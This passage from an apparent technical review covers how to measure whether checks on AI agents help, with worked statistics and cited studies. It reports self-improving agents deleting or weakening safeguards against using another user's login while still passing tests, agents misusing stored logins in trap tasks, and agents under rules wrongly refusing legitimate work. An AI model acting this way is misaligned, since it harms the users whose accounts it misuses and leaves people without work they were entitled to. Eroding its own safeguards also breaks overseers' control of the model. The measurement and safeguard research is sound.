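| Mistake stays, oracle chooses the next two actions | 58.3% (47.6 to 69.1) |

The result for one later action covers only the 51 runs in which the randomly chosen step came after the mistake. Correcting the pivotal step worked about equally well for early, middle and late mistakes, with success rates of 57% to 63%.

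Letting the agent choose again added nothing, while supplying the correct action added about 51 points. This suggests that nearly all the benefit came from the supplied action, but letting the agent choose again is a poor test of blocking. The agent didn't learn that its action was wrong, and the model gave the mistaken action a median probability of 0.999, so it would nearly always have chosen the same action again. A real block would at least prevent that action, and the agent might then choose a better one.

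When the researchers left the mistake in place and supplied the next two actions, success was almost as high as when they corrected the mistake. In this simulation, an agent can put down the wrong object and pick up the right one. A wrongly cancelled booking may be impossible to restore, so advice given after that mistake could help far less.

The 59% is an upper bound on what a check could achieve by correcting that one step, because the oracle has information about which step went wrong and which action is best. A real check has to work out both from incomplete information. Two larger models read each whole run and its outcome, and could name up to five suspect steps. Even then, at least one suspect was within a step of the first pivotal mistake in only 78% of failed runs on average.

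Even with the oracle, the gain is smaller when measured over all tasks. An increase of 51 points in 72 runs is about 37 more successes, or 26 points over the 140 tasks. That figure assumes the check disrupts no successful runs, because He and colleagues replayed only failed ones. A real check would also interrupt some of the 29 runs that succeeded without help.

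## How should an experiment measure the effect?

The basic experiment runs the same tasks with and without the check and compares how many succeed. Because agents often get different results when they repeat a task, it also needs a second set of runs without the check, to show how many outcomes change by chance. This works like the no-op replays in *MASIF*, except that it repeats the whole task. A full procedure has six steps:

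1. Before running anything, write down what counts as success, which comparison will decide the question and how many tasks to run.
2. Choose the unit of analysis. This is normally the task, however many times the agent attempts it, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty and any faults in its scoring.
3. Run every task without the check, with the check, and once more without it. Mix the three conditions in random order over the same period, so that a change in the model or its servers affects them equally.
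4. Log every block, including the proposed action, the state of the system and what the agent did next.
5. Have someone who doesn't know how the tasks ended label a random sample of blocks as true or false, along with a sample of the items the check allowed.
6. Calculate the net effect, with a confidence interval obtained by resampling tasks.

To resample, a program draws tasks at random from the experiment, sometimes picking the same one more than once, until it has as many tasks as the experiment did. It keeps all the runs of each task together and recalculates the net effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual runs instead would treat five attempts at one task as five different tasks, making the interval too narrow.

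### How many tasks does it take?

In the 1,000-task example, the check recovers 30 tasks and disrupts 14. If the check had no effect, each of these 44 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √44, or 6.6. The observed difference of 16 is about 2.4 standard deviations (*z* = 16/√44). A check with no effect would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

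If chance differences between runs also turn 100 failures into successes and 100 successes into failures, the counts become 130 and 114. The difference is still 16, but *z* falls to 16/√244, or about 1.0. A useless check would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

Real agents vary about this much between identical runs. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) had agents attempt 87 command-line tasks twice under the same conditions. Depending on the model, 16 to 19 of the tasks (about 20%) succeeded in only one of the two attempts. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, doesn't eliminate the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 web development tasks (11.5%) changed outcome between two runs of the same configuration at that setting. In *ReFold* (2026), one configuration solved 17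 of 50 tasks the first time and 25 the second. A check added between those two runs would have appeared to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points.

The number of tasks an experiment needs depends on the design. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with different tasks in each condition needs about

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

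tasks per condition. With the same tasks in both conditions, the expression in square brackets becomes the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two. For a rise from 70.0% to 71.6%, this gives the following numbers.

| Design | Tasks per condition |
|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 12,700 |
| Same tasks, 200 chance changes per 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Same tasks, no chance changes | 1,350 |

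Repeating a benchmark also reduces the noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that if the overall score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. But repetition only averages out differences between runs. If the benchmark's 50 tasks happen to suit the check, they will suit it in every run, so an operator who wants to know how the check will do on future requests learns more from new tasks than from repeated runs.

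### Recoveries that would have happened anyway

Chance differences between runs inflate both the recovery rate *r* and the disruption rate *d*. In the example, *r* rises from 10% to 43% (130 of 300 failures) and *d* from 2% to 16% (114 of 700 successes). The net effect is still 1.6 points because, on average, chance adds the same number of tasks to both counts.

The inflated rates give wrong predictions when someone applies them to another agent. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, the true rates predict a gain of 0.4 points, while the inflated ones predict a loss of 4.4. The second set of runs without the check can be used to correct the rates. It would show "recovery" in 33% of failures and "disruption" in 14% of successes, and subtracting these from the inflated rates gives the true rates of 10% and 2%.

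*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to a simulated robot arm. When the arm seemed stuck, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then returned control to the main model. The researchers ran each scene with the corrector, without it, and without it again as a placebo. They had 972 pairs of runs for each of four tasks. The table shows the result for one task, hitting a block with a hammer.

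| | Second run without the corrector | Run with the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that became successes | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Successes that became failures | 36.8% | 29.1% |

About two thirds of the apparent rescues would therefore have happened on a plain rerun. After subtracting these, the corrector rescued 20.4% of failures, and its disruption rate was −7.6%. The rate is negative because some runs that succeeded the first time would have failed on a rerun, and the corrector prevented some of those failures. The robot succeeded 54% of the time by itself, so the net effect is 0.46 × 20.4 + 0.54 × 7.6 = 13.5 points, the same as before the subtraction. On the other three tasks, the changes were +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points, none distinguishable from zero.

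Sheng and colleagues also compared the corrector with much simpler remedies. A script that waited a fixed time and then moved the arm back to an earlier position raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points, which was not detectably different from the trained corrector's gain. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points. By their calculation, a system that could recognise a failed attempt, reset the scene and start again would gain about 19.9 points. Any check that triggers a new attempt should have to outperform a plain retry, and the corrector probably would not.

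### Placebos that interrupt

A plain rerun measures how much results vary by chance, but it can't show whether an agent improves merely because something interrupted it. Agarwal and Jain tested for this using rules triggered by states that they had seen precede failures. One rule applies when an agent is about to finish but its server will shut down with the current session. The rule tells the agent to relaunch the server independently of the session and test it. In a placebo condition, agents were interrupted at the same moments but received general advice to review their work.

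On the 14 tasks the rules were meant for, with two attempts each, agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules, 10 with the placebo and 11 with neither. Agents told on every task to verify their work succeeded in 11 attempts, and those told to reconsider it succeeded in 12. The content of the rules therefore seems to matter more than the interruption. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the interval for the difference between the real rules and the placebo runs from 7.1 to 46.4 percentage points (p = 0.061).

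This placebo is a poor model for a check that blocks. Two of the real rules refused an action, but their placebo versions only gave advice, because the researchers feared that repeated refusals without a reason would leave agents stuck. The comparison therefore can't show how much an arbitrary refusal would change an agent's behaviour.

Even a neutral message may have an effect. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) tested two sets of short written lessons on how an agent should use its tools. For comparison, they tested a note saying only that the agent could call functions to handle the user's requests. Success was 4.5 points higher with this note than with no note (0.7 to 8.4), a larger gain than either set of lessons produced. They treat the finding as exploratory, but it is a good reason to compare the explanation in a rejection message with a neutral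 message of similar length.

### Alarms that recognise hard tasks

Some checks act on a prediction that the run will fail, and such a predictor can get a high AUROC just by telling hard tasks from easy ones. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs of failed and successful runs used to compute the AUROC combined runs from different tasks or different models. In one dataset, a score based only on how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945.

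The researchers also simulated monitors of varying accuracy to find out how accurate a monitor must be for stopping doubtful runs early to free enough computing to solve more tasks. On one coding benchmark, the monitor needed an AUROC within a task of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Real monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish three causes of failure in coding agents. A hard issue may need a human, a weak model should be replaced with a stronger one, and only a bad run by a capable model calls for a retry. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical agent that solves 90% of easy issues and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each.

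Suppose an alarm goes off on every hard issue and never on an easy one. It catches 90% of all failures, and 90% of its alarms are correct. Restarting the flagged runs would still not raise the success rate, because the new attempts also succeed 10% of the time. Retrying would help with the few failures on easy issues, where a second attempt succeeds 90% of the time, but the alarm misses those failures.

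Real predictors behaved much like this alarm. On 2,840 runs by seven models, predictors that read the first 20 steps reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models failed on the same issue reached 0.92. Adding the predictors to what was already known about the issue and the model did not measurably improve prediction. Shi and Assunção propose judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions that use the same number of attempts. This amounts to measuring the net effect against a plain retry.

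### Comparisons that mislead

The easiest comparison to make from a log, between runs in which the check fired and runs in which it didn't, is almost useless for measuring the check's effect, because blocks tend to occur in runs that are already going wrong. Reddy and colleagues sorted airline tasks by whether a rule fired, which is a milder case of the same problem because the sorting relies on the guarded runs alone.

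Agarwal and Jain avoided the problem by choosing the 14 tasks from their descriptions before any run began. An evaluator can also run the check silently in the condition without blocking and record the first action it would have rejected. The conditions don't differ until that point, so runs in which the check blocked an action can be compared with runs in which it would have blocked one. Later blocks are not comparable, because by then the agents have had different experiences.

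If guarded and unguarded tasks write to the same memory store, the check also protects the unguarded tasks from false records, and the experiment underestimates its value. Accurate memories can also do damage. Mitra and Saluja cite research in which memories of harmless sessions led agents to skip confirmation in later high-stakes tasks. Each condition therefore needs its own stores, and the unit of analysis becomes the store. An experiment with 1,000 tasks spread over 20 stores has only 20 units. That may be far too few, because Chen and colleagues found that stores with the same starting point can end up almost entirely true or almost entirely false.

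A check will also look better than it is on the tasks used to choose or tune it. Mitra and Saluja switched lessons on and off at random over thousands of runs and kept the one that passed their test. Its estimated gain was 4.9 points in those runs, but its effect on new tasks was −0.3 points (−3.7 to +3.1). Sheng and colleagues' corrector gained an average of 6.9 points on the scenes used in development and 3.9 on new ones.

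*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces such false gains to three practices: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and designing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks. In its experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing acceptance rules were not real improvements, compared with none under the paper's own rule. That rule requires stronger evidence as the number of possible comparisons grows, and the model is shown only which change was accepted, not the scores. A developer with a handful of rules to test can use a simpler method, which is to set some tasks aside and use them once, at the end.

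### Faulty scoring

The success rate is only as reliable as the program that scores the tasks. Mitra and Saluja had two AI reviewers examine test items from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They judged 146 of 240 held-out items (61%) clearly defective, almost always because the scorer would reject a correct response. The reviewers never saw an agent's runs, and the researchers finalized the list of defects before looking at the results, so they couldn't discard items to suit a conclusion.

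If scoring errors are unrelated to the check, they shrink the measured effect. If the scorer rejects a share *a* of real successes and accepts a share *b* of real failures, the measured net effect is (1 − *a* − *b*) times the true one. With *a* at 30% and *b* at zero, a true gain of 1.6 points is measured as 1.1, so detecting it takes more tasks.

Errors related to the check are worse because they can create an effect or hide one. They created most of the apparent gain on physical constants in the chemistry study by Polat and colleagues. In Mitra and Saluja's study, lessons made almost no difference over all the held-out items, but on the sound items, success was about 6 points lower with lessons than without. That drop could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 after correction for multiple tests), so it doesn't prove that the lessons do harm, but it is a reason to repair the benchmark.

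### Silent running

An operator who can't run a full experiment can still learn something by having the check record what it would have blocked but block nothing. *Mind the GAP* (2026) calls this "observe" mode, in which the agent sees what it would see with no check.

Running the check silently, so that it logs what it would block without blocking it, gives a sample of would-be blocks to label as true or false. It also sets limits on the net effect of a check that changes nothing unless it blocks. Suppose the check would have fired in 200 of 1,000 tasks, and 90 of those 200 failed while 110 succeeded. At best, blocking would have made all 90 failures succeed, and at worst it would have made all 110 successes fail. The net effect on the success rate is therefore between −11 and +9 percentage points, apart from chance. These limits are wide, but they are narrower and more useful when a check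 would rarely fire.

A log of unguarded runs can't show what agents would do after a refusal. In the unguarded runs of Sankar and colleagues, forbidden calls were found to have changed data in only 28 conversations. This count might suggest that a check would have a small benefit, but it understates the possible harm. The live check also refused forbidden calls that would have changed nothing, and when it refused calls without giving reasons, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% (p = 0.007), a net loss of about 50 conversations. When the check gave reasons, success was no longer clearly below the unguarded rate (p = 0.21).

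Silent running is better suited to finding faults in the check. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tested a check that looks for invented content in an assistant's messages. When switched on, it lowers a quality score and alerts a person, but doesn't block anything. Its first silent run revealed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the next 26 days produced no others. The check then ran switched on for 12 days and flagged nothing. Following rules written in advance, Wu reports its live precision as undefined instead of counting the quiet period as a success.

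A check that blocks nothing may also be broken. During development, Wu's check appeared to be switched on but had no effect. Regular tests with known errors would expose such a fault, but they wouldn't show that the check can catch new kinds of errors. Wu's fixed rules caught all six known failures in a test set but none of the four unfamiliar ones.

### Random switching and staged rollout

Where mistakes are reversible, an operator can switch the check off at random for some live tasks. Live requests rarely repeat, so each condition gets different tasks, and the example would need about 25,400 tasks in total. A more efficient method is to run the check silently until it would first block something, and only then decide at random whether it blocks for the rest of that task. The 1.6-point effect over all tasks is an 8-point effect in the 20% of tasks where the check would block something.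 Detecting 8 points takes at most about 610 of those tasks per condition, or 6,100 tasks overall.

This method deliberately lets some suspected errors through, which may be acceptable for a draft email but not for a payment to a stranger. It also will not reveal much about harms so rare that a few thousand tasks contain none.

In a staged rollout, the operator introduces the check gradually and compares results before and after. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026; not Agarwal and Jain's work of the same title) describes one at Meta. The company tests new versions of its recommendation software on recorded user requests, and some of the test traffic reaches live services. Meta added three protections in stages: separate copies of some services, monitors that cancel a test when a service it uses becomes unhealthy, and a limit on the machines a test can reach.

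Of the tests studied, 46% ran before the rollout, 8% during it and 46% afterwards. Faults still occurred in the 81 days after the rollout, but Nadgowda and colleagues' measure of the burden from the targeted failures fell to zero. A drop in testing can't explain the fall, because equal numbers of tests ran before and after the rollout. Other changes over the same months might explain it, and the researchers say the result is "not a causal estimate" of a reduction in faults.

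Before-and-after comparisons are risky because results can vary even when nothing changes. Sheng and colleagues ran the same robot code on the same scenes in eleven rounds, and the success rate without the corrector varied by 14.5 points, more than the corrector's effect. An operator with several sites can reduce this risk by switching the check on at one site at a time, in random order, and comparing those sites with the ones still waiting during the same weeks. The sites need to depend on separate services, because otherwise a fault at one site can affect results at the others. Meta's test platform has this problem, since the old and new versions of the software may call the same live service.

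## How does a check's value depend on other checks and on the model?

A check's marginal value is what it adds to the checks and the model already in place. This value can change even if the check doesn't, because another check may start catching the same errors or a new model may stop making them.

Suppose an agent makes 100 harmful errors. Check A alone would stop 80 of them. Check B alone would stop 70, including 60 that A would also stop. Together they would stop 80 + 70 − 60 = 90.

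| | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped with no other check in place | 80 | 70 |
| Errors stopped that the other check misses | 20 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 50 | 40 |

An operator who has no checks and can run only one should compare the 80 errors A stops with the 70 B stops. An operator who already has B and is deciding whether to add A should use 20, because B already stops the other 60. If both checks are running, removing A would also let 20 more errors through, and removing B would let 10 more through. Removing both would let 90 more through, far more than the sum of 30, so a small loss from removing either check alone doesn't show that both can be removed.

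The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among contributors. Each contributor's value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Two checks have only two possible orders. The values of 50 and 40 add up to the 90 errors stopped, while the rows above add up to 150 and 30, so Shapley values are a fair way to share credit, for example between the teams that built the checks.

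The number of blocks a log shows for each check depends on the order in which the checks run. Suppose checks A and B together stop the same 90 errors in either order. The log shows 80 blocks for A and 10 for B if A runs first, but 20 for A and 70 for B if B runs first.

Overlap also limits tests that remove one rule at a time, as Reddy and colleagues did with their airline rules. If two rules would block the same call, removing either one alone changes nothing, even if the two together account for all the benefit. A complete test needs every combination of checks, which means 4 conditions for two checks and 16 for four.

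### Two filters on one store of facts

*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested a model with two overlapping filters, using neither, each alone, and both together. The model answers questions from a store of facts. The arrival filter scores each new fact on its source and novelty and admits only those above a threshold. With the retrieval filter, the model judges each fact it retrieves before answering. In both test sets, false facts outnumbered true ones four to one.

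| Filters in use | Accuracy, made-up facts | Accuracy, Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 84.9% |
| Retrieval only | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Arrival only | 100% | 96.8% |
| Both | 93.8% | 98.2% |

On the Wikipedia facts, the retrieval filter adds 12.8 points when used alone but only 1.4 when the arrival filter is already in place, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The retrieval filter also raises the number of model calls per question from one to nine, which may be reasonable when it is used alone but is hard to justify for 1.4 points.

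On the made-up facts, adding the retrieval filter to the arrival filter lowered accuracy by 6 points because the retrieval filter sometimes rejected true facts. Its Shapley value is still 37.5 points, the average of that loss and the 81-point gain from using it alone. A high Shapley value therefore does not show that a check is worth keeping. The loss is uncertain because the scores are consistent with a test of only 16 questions, where a single wrong answer would account for it.

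### Birnbaum's importance measure

Reliability engineers use a related measure for the parts of a system, named after the Hungarian-American professor Zygmund William Birnbaum. As Wolfram's *BirnbaumImportance* defines it, a part's importance is the reliability the system would gain if a perfect part replaced a failed one. In terms of failures,

importance of a part = P(system fails if the part has failed) − P(system fails if the part works).

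Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* defines it as the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the part's. The two definitions agree when parts fail independently, because the system's failure probability is then a linear function of the part's.

For each of the 100 errors, the system fails if the error gets past both checks. The 30 errors that B misses all get through if A has failed, and none do if A works perfectly, so A's importance is 0.30. By the same reasoning, B's is 0.20. A check's importance doesn't depend on how good that check is. A's importance is the share of errors that B misses, while its marginal value is the 20 of those 30 errors that it stops. Improving B would lower A's importance even if A stayed the same.

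### Why later checks stop less

In the example, B stops 60 of the 80 errors that A stops (75%), but only 10 of the 20 that A misses (50%). One would expect this if some errors are harder to detect than others, because the first check removes the easy ones.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this does to a chain of verifiers. A verifier is a check that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, and the system releases an answer only if every verifier accepts it. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of fooling a verifier. All *k* verifiers then accept it with probability α^*k*, and the share of wrong answers that survive, *m_k*, is the average of α^*k* over all wrong answers. If a share *g* of the answers is right at the start and the verifiers never reject a right answer, the share of right answers among those released is

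*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)·*m_k*).

If α is 0.3 for every wrong answer, *m_k* falls from 30% to 9% to 2.7% over the first three verifiers. If α varies between wrong answers but still averages 0.3, *m_k* falls more slowly because the convincing ones keep passing. Han's main example starts with half the answers right and assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

| Number of verifiers | Share of remaining wrong answers that the last one stops | Released answers that are right | The same, if errors were independent |
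|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 49% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 38% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 26% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 14% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

With five verifiers, 47 of every 1,000 released answers are wrong, but an operator who assumes the verifiers err independently would expect only about 2. If 10% of wrong answers fool every verifier, at most 91% of released answers can be right, however many verifiers the operator adds.

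Adding another verifier can also lower accuracy, because real verifiers reject some right answers too. Han's second example keeps the same wrong answers but lets right answers also vary in how convincing they are. The first verifier accepts 67% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, because the wrong answers that get that far are the most convincing. Accuracy among the released answers peaks at 78.7% with five verifiers and falls to 62.3% with twenty.

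When the system can't replace a rejected answer, as in this second model, downstream success starts to fall with the first verifier. Of 100 answers, 50 are right at the start, about 33 right answers remain after one verifier, and 9 remain after five. Adding verifiers makes the released answers more accurate at first, but fewer tasks end with a right answer.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so we don't know how closely real verifiers follow these curves. Some evidence suggests that correlation is strong when a model checks its own work. Han cites research in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output, but caught the same errors when they came from outside. An operator can estimate the correlation by running a verifier twice on each of a set of wrong answers from the system's own model. If the two verdicts usually agree, a different kind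 of check, such as a database lookup or a model from another family, will probably add more than another copy of the same verifier.

### A check that caught nothing new

In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a check whose marginal value appeared to be zero. AI agents were writing code for his software project, and each proposed change needed a file stating which parts of the code it would touch, how risky it was and which tests supported it. Riskier changes also needed a fresh record of those tests passing.

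Over the last hundred automated runs, about a week of work, the check rejected four changes. Each time, a listed test had failed, and the project's ordinary test jobs also failed on that test. No change went outside its declared scope. The check therefore made four true blocks but prevented no corruptions.

The check required more test records as the amount of work grew, because a pending change needed a new one each time other code entered the main version. In a busy week, a single change could need five or six new records. Meiklejohn removed the check and kept the ordinary tests.

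The case against the duplicate test runs is strong, since a second run of the same test will usually fail for the same reason. The evidence on the scope rule, which no other check duplicated, is weaker. If the runs were independent, zero violations in 100 runs would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3%. The agents may also have stayed within scope partly because they had to declare it.

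### Safeguards that disappear without visible harm

A developer who removes one of several overlapping checks can see what remains, but an automated process that removes them one after another may not detect the lost protection. Some agents now improve themselves by rewriting the instructions around a fixed model and keeping a rewrite if it scores better on a batch of tasks. So, Liu and Long found in *Masked Erosion* (2026) that this process can remove redundant safeguards while the agent still appears safe in every test.

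Their main experiment used an agent whose notes contain login details for several apps. In the trap tasks, the login noted for the app in question belongs to another user. Four written safeguards discourage the agent from using it:

- a label on each note that names its owner
- a rule to compare the noted login with the user's own
- a rule to check the account after logging in
- a rule never to use another person's login

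These four safeguards are instructions to the model, but they overlap in the same way as software checks that block calls. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent misused a login in 69% of trap tasks without safeguards and in none with all four. The label alone also prevented all misuse, and the comparison rule alone reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers call an agent protected if it misuses logins in at most 5% of trap tasks. When the agent stayed protected after a safeguard was deleted, the deletion caused new misuse in only 1.6% of trap tasks. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so it would reveal any of this new misuse about 6% of the time. The deletion still reduces the margin, which is the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the agent unprotected. With all four safeguards, the margin was two.

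The researchers then proposed one deletion per round for eight rounds and compared conditions for accepting the deletions, with six agents per condition. They also tested the resulting instructions with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| Condition for accepting a deletion | Agents left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
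| More tasks solved, and no new misuse in 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and still protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Under the first condition, the process accepted 48% of deletions, mostly by luck. The resulting agents solved 36% of ordinary tasks in a final test, compared with 40% for the original. An audit for misuse kept the agents protected, but one more deletion could then have removed that protection from most of them.

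The third condition is the margin test that So and colleagues propose. The test removes each remaining safeguard in turn, runs 30 trap tasks, and rejects the deletion if misuse exceeds 5% in any of these trials. It wrongly accepted a deletion in 4 of 22 decisions. Thirty runs are too few to judge reliably near the 5% limit. A set of safeguards with a true misuse rate of 10% would pass 18% of the time.

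The margin test also can't detect a safeguard that is still present but has become weaker. In all three trials where a model was free to reword the instructions, it weakened the comparison rule and the test missed the change. One rewrite in the study kept the account check but applied it only when the agent already doubted who owned the login. With no other safeguard in place, this version allowed misuse in 63% of trap tasks, compared with 38% for the original wording.

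Requiring a significant gain worked best in the table, but only because these safeguards had little effect on success. In another simulation, the agent had three steps to delete old entries from a computer system, and the safeguards used up steps. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore improved success on ordinary tasks, which was all the process measured, and even with the significance test, 7 of 12 agents ended up unprotected.

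More data made this problem worse. When one safeguard lowered success by 15 points, all six agents stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection with batches of 40. Larger batches give a more precise measure of success, which makes it easier to justify deleting any safeguard that lowers success.

In the three-step simulation, the margin test kept all six agents protected, but their solve rate on ordinary tasks was 35 points lower than that of agents under the first condition. Preventing edits to the one essential safeguard also protected all six and lowered the solve rate by only 5 points, but it requires knowing which safeguard is essential.

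The researchers planted most of the deletions themselves, so the results don't show how often real self-improving agents lose safeguards. In three runs of an existing optimiser, GEPA, every login rule survived word for word. But two of the three final versions also contained a separate instruction to use the stored logins, and with the weaker model those two versions led to misuse in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs.

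### The same safeguards with another model

Safeguards that are interchangeable for one model may not be for another, which is why the weaker model did badly with the stripped instructions. With DeepSeek, either the label or the comparison rule was enough to prevent almost all misuse. With Qwen3-30B, misuse was 13% with the label alone and 60% with the comparison rule alone, the same as with no safeguards. A developer using DeepSeek with only the comparison rule would have seen almost no misuse until they switched to Qwen3-30B.

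Qwen3-30B is an extreme case because it solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, instructions that had passed the looser conditions led to only about 2.5 points more misuse than instructions that had passed the significance test.

A capable model can also make a check redundant by itself. In the retail shop of *τ²-Bench*, DeepSeek still asked for the customer's confirmation before all 136 changes after the instruction to do so was deleted. The instruction had no measurable value with DeepSeek, though it might with another model.

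Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, compared three models on the AFT-Bench benchmark, using the same tasks, tools and deliberately triggered faults. In one set of tests, a tool reported success when the requested change had not happened, or failure when it had. Verification let the agent look up the true state before giving its final report.

Verification reduced incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points over 144 pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5), but the effect varied widely by model. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but its reports were already cautious enough to avoid the false claims that verification was meant to correct.

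Other mechanisms helped all three models equally. Being able to resume an operation after a fault interrupted it raised the recovery rate by 100 points for every model. Wang's explanation is that better reasoning can't replace missing information. If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, the agent sees the same timeout as if the payment had failed, so even an excellent model can't know whether to pay again.

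This suggests that, as models improve, a check will keep its value if it supplies information they can't otherwise get, but lose value if it corrects careless behaviour. The evidence for this distinction is limited, because the comparison between models uses only eight groups of tasks. Wang also triggered every fault on purpose, so the gains apply when a fault occurs and would be much smaller averaged over ordinary work.

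### What the model already knows

The arrival filter that Zahn and Chana tested helped most with material the model had learned least about in training. They tested it on Wikipedia facts, findings from research papers published after the model's training, and invented measurements of how strongly drugs bind to their targets. The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to accuracy.

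| False facts per true fact | Wikipedia | Recent papers | Invented drug data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | +12.8 | +26.0 | +35.2 |
| 8 | +25.1 | +48.4 | +64.6 |

With eight false facts per true one, accuracy with the filter was between 94% and 98% on all three subjects. Without it, accuracy fell to 73% on Wikipedia facts, 45% on recent papers and 32% on invented drug data, so the filter's gain varied by subject. A model can answer correctly despite a false entry in the store if its training covered the fact, such as a country's capital, but the invented drug measurements were not in its training. With only two false facts per true one, the filter made little difference even on the drug data.

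The comparison is between subjects, not models, and the false facts also differed. The false facts about recent papers used plausible values and units from the same field, which probably made them harder to spot than those about famous people and places. A cleaner test would use the same store with models that have different levels of knowledge of its contents. The explanation is still plausible, because Chen and colleagues found that models copy a stored falsehood less often when they have good knowledge of the subject.

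The filter's value also depends on the quality of its evidence. In another test, Zahn and Chana made 5% of the trusted sources wrong, and accuracy with the filter fell from 98% to 78%.

A check's measured value therefore applies only to the model, checks and tasks used to measure it. The chemistry check and the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* also had very different effects on different models. When developers change the model, they should measure again with no checks, with all the checks, and with each check removed in turn. If a check is meant to prevent a rare harm, the new measurement also needs trap tasks that provoke that harm, since a batch of ordinary tasks may never trigger the check.

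## When is a check worth having if success does not rise?

A check can be worth having even if it lowers the success rate, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the lost successes and the cost of running it. The success rate doesn't measure this harm because it counts every failure the same. An agent that refunds the wrong order and reports success fails the task, as does one that gives up and asks a human for help, but the first failure usually does more harm.

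### Successes that break the rules

A run can also count as a success despite violating the policy. In the retail shop, Yu and colleagues found no gain in success from their automatically generated rules. They then rescored the same runs, counting a run as a success only if it also broke no clause in a separate, hand-written version of the policy. By this stricter measure, the rules raised success from 41.0% to 47.8%, a gain of 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 11.8).

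Over 456 conversations, the number of forbidden calls to change the database fell from 188 without the rules to 40 with them. The agents did not achieve this by doing less, since the rules let through 582 calls in total, nearly as many as the 611 made without them.

If one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The check is therefore worth more to a shop that requires separate approval for each change.

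### Refusal as the correct ending

Some requests should end without the customer getting what she asked for. Under the airline's policy, if a passenger has already flown part of a trip, the agent can't cancel the rest and has to transfer her to a human. A scorer that checked only whether the trip was cancelled would count the transfer as a failure.

*AgentGuard* illustrates how much the scoring of refusals matters. The study gave the coding agent Claude Code 100 tasks, each with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted each task three times with 15 rules drawn from earlier failures and three times without them. An attempt succeeded only if the agent handled the problem properly (for example, by refusing or asking for clarification), finished all the legitimate work still possible, and did nothing else wrong.

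| | Without the rules | With the rules | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task succeeded | 21.7% | 35.0% | +13.3 (5.3 to 21.7) |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +37.7 (28.3 to 47.0) |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 (−17.0 to 3.0) |

An evaluator who measured only the legitimate work would see success drop by 7 points, and might discard rules that raised it by 13 points once correct refusals counted. But in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules, the agent wrongly refused or abandoned legitimate work that it could have done safely, which never happened without the rules. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether refusing is right at each step of a task.

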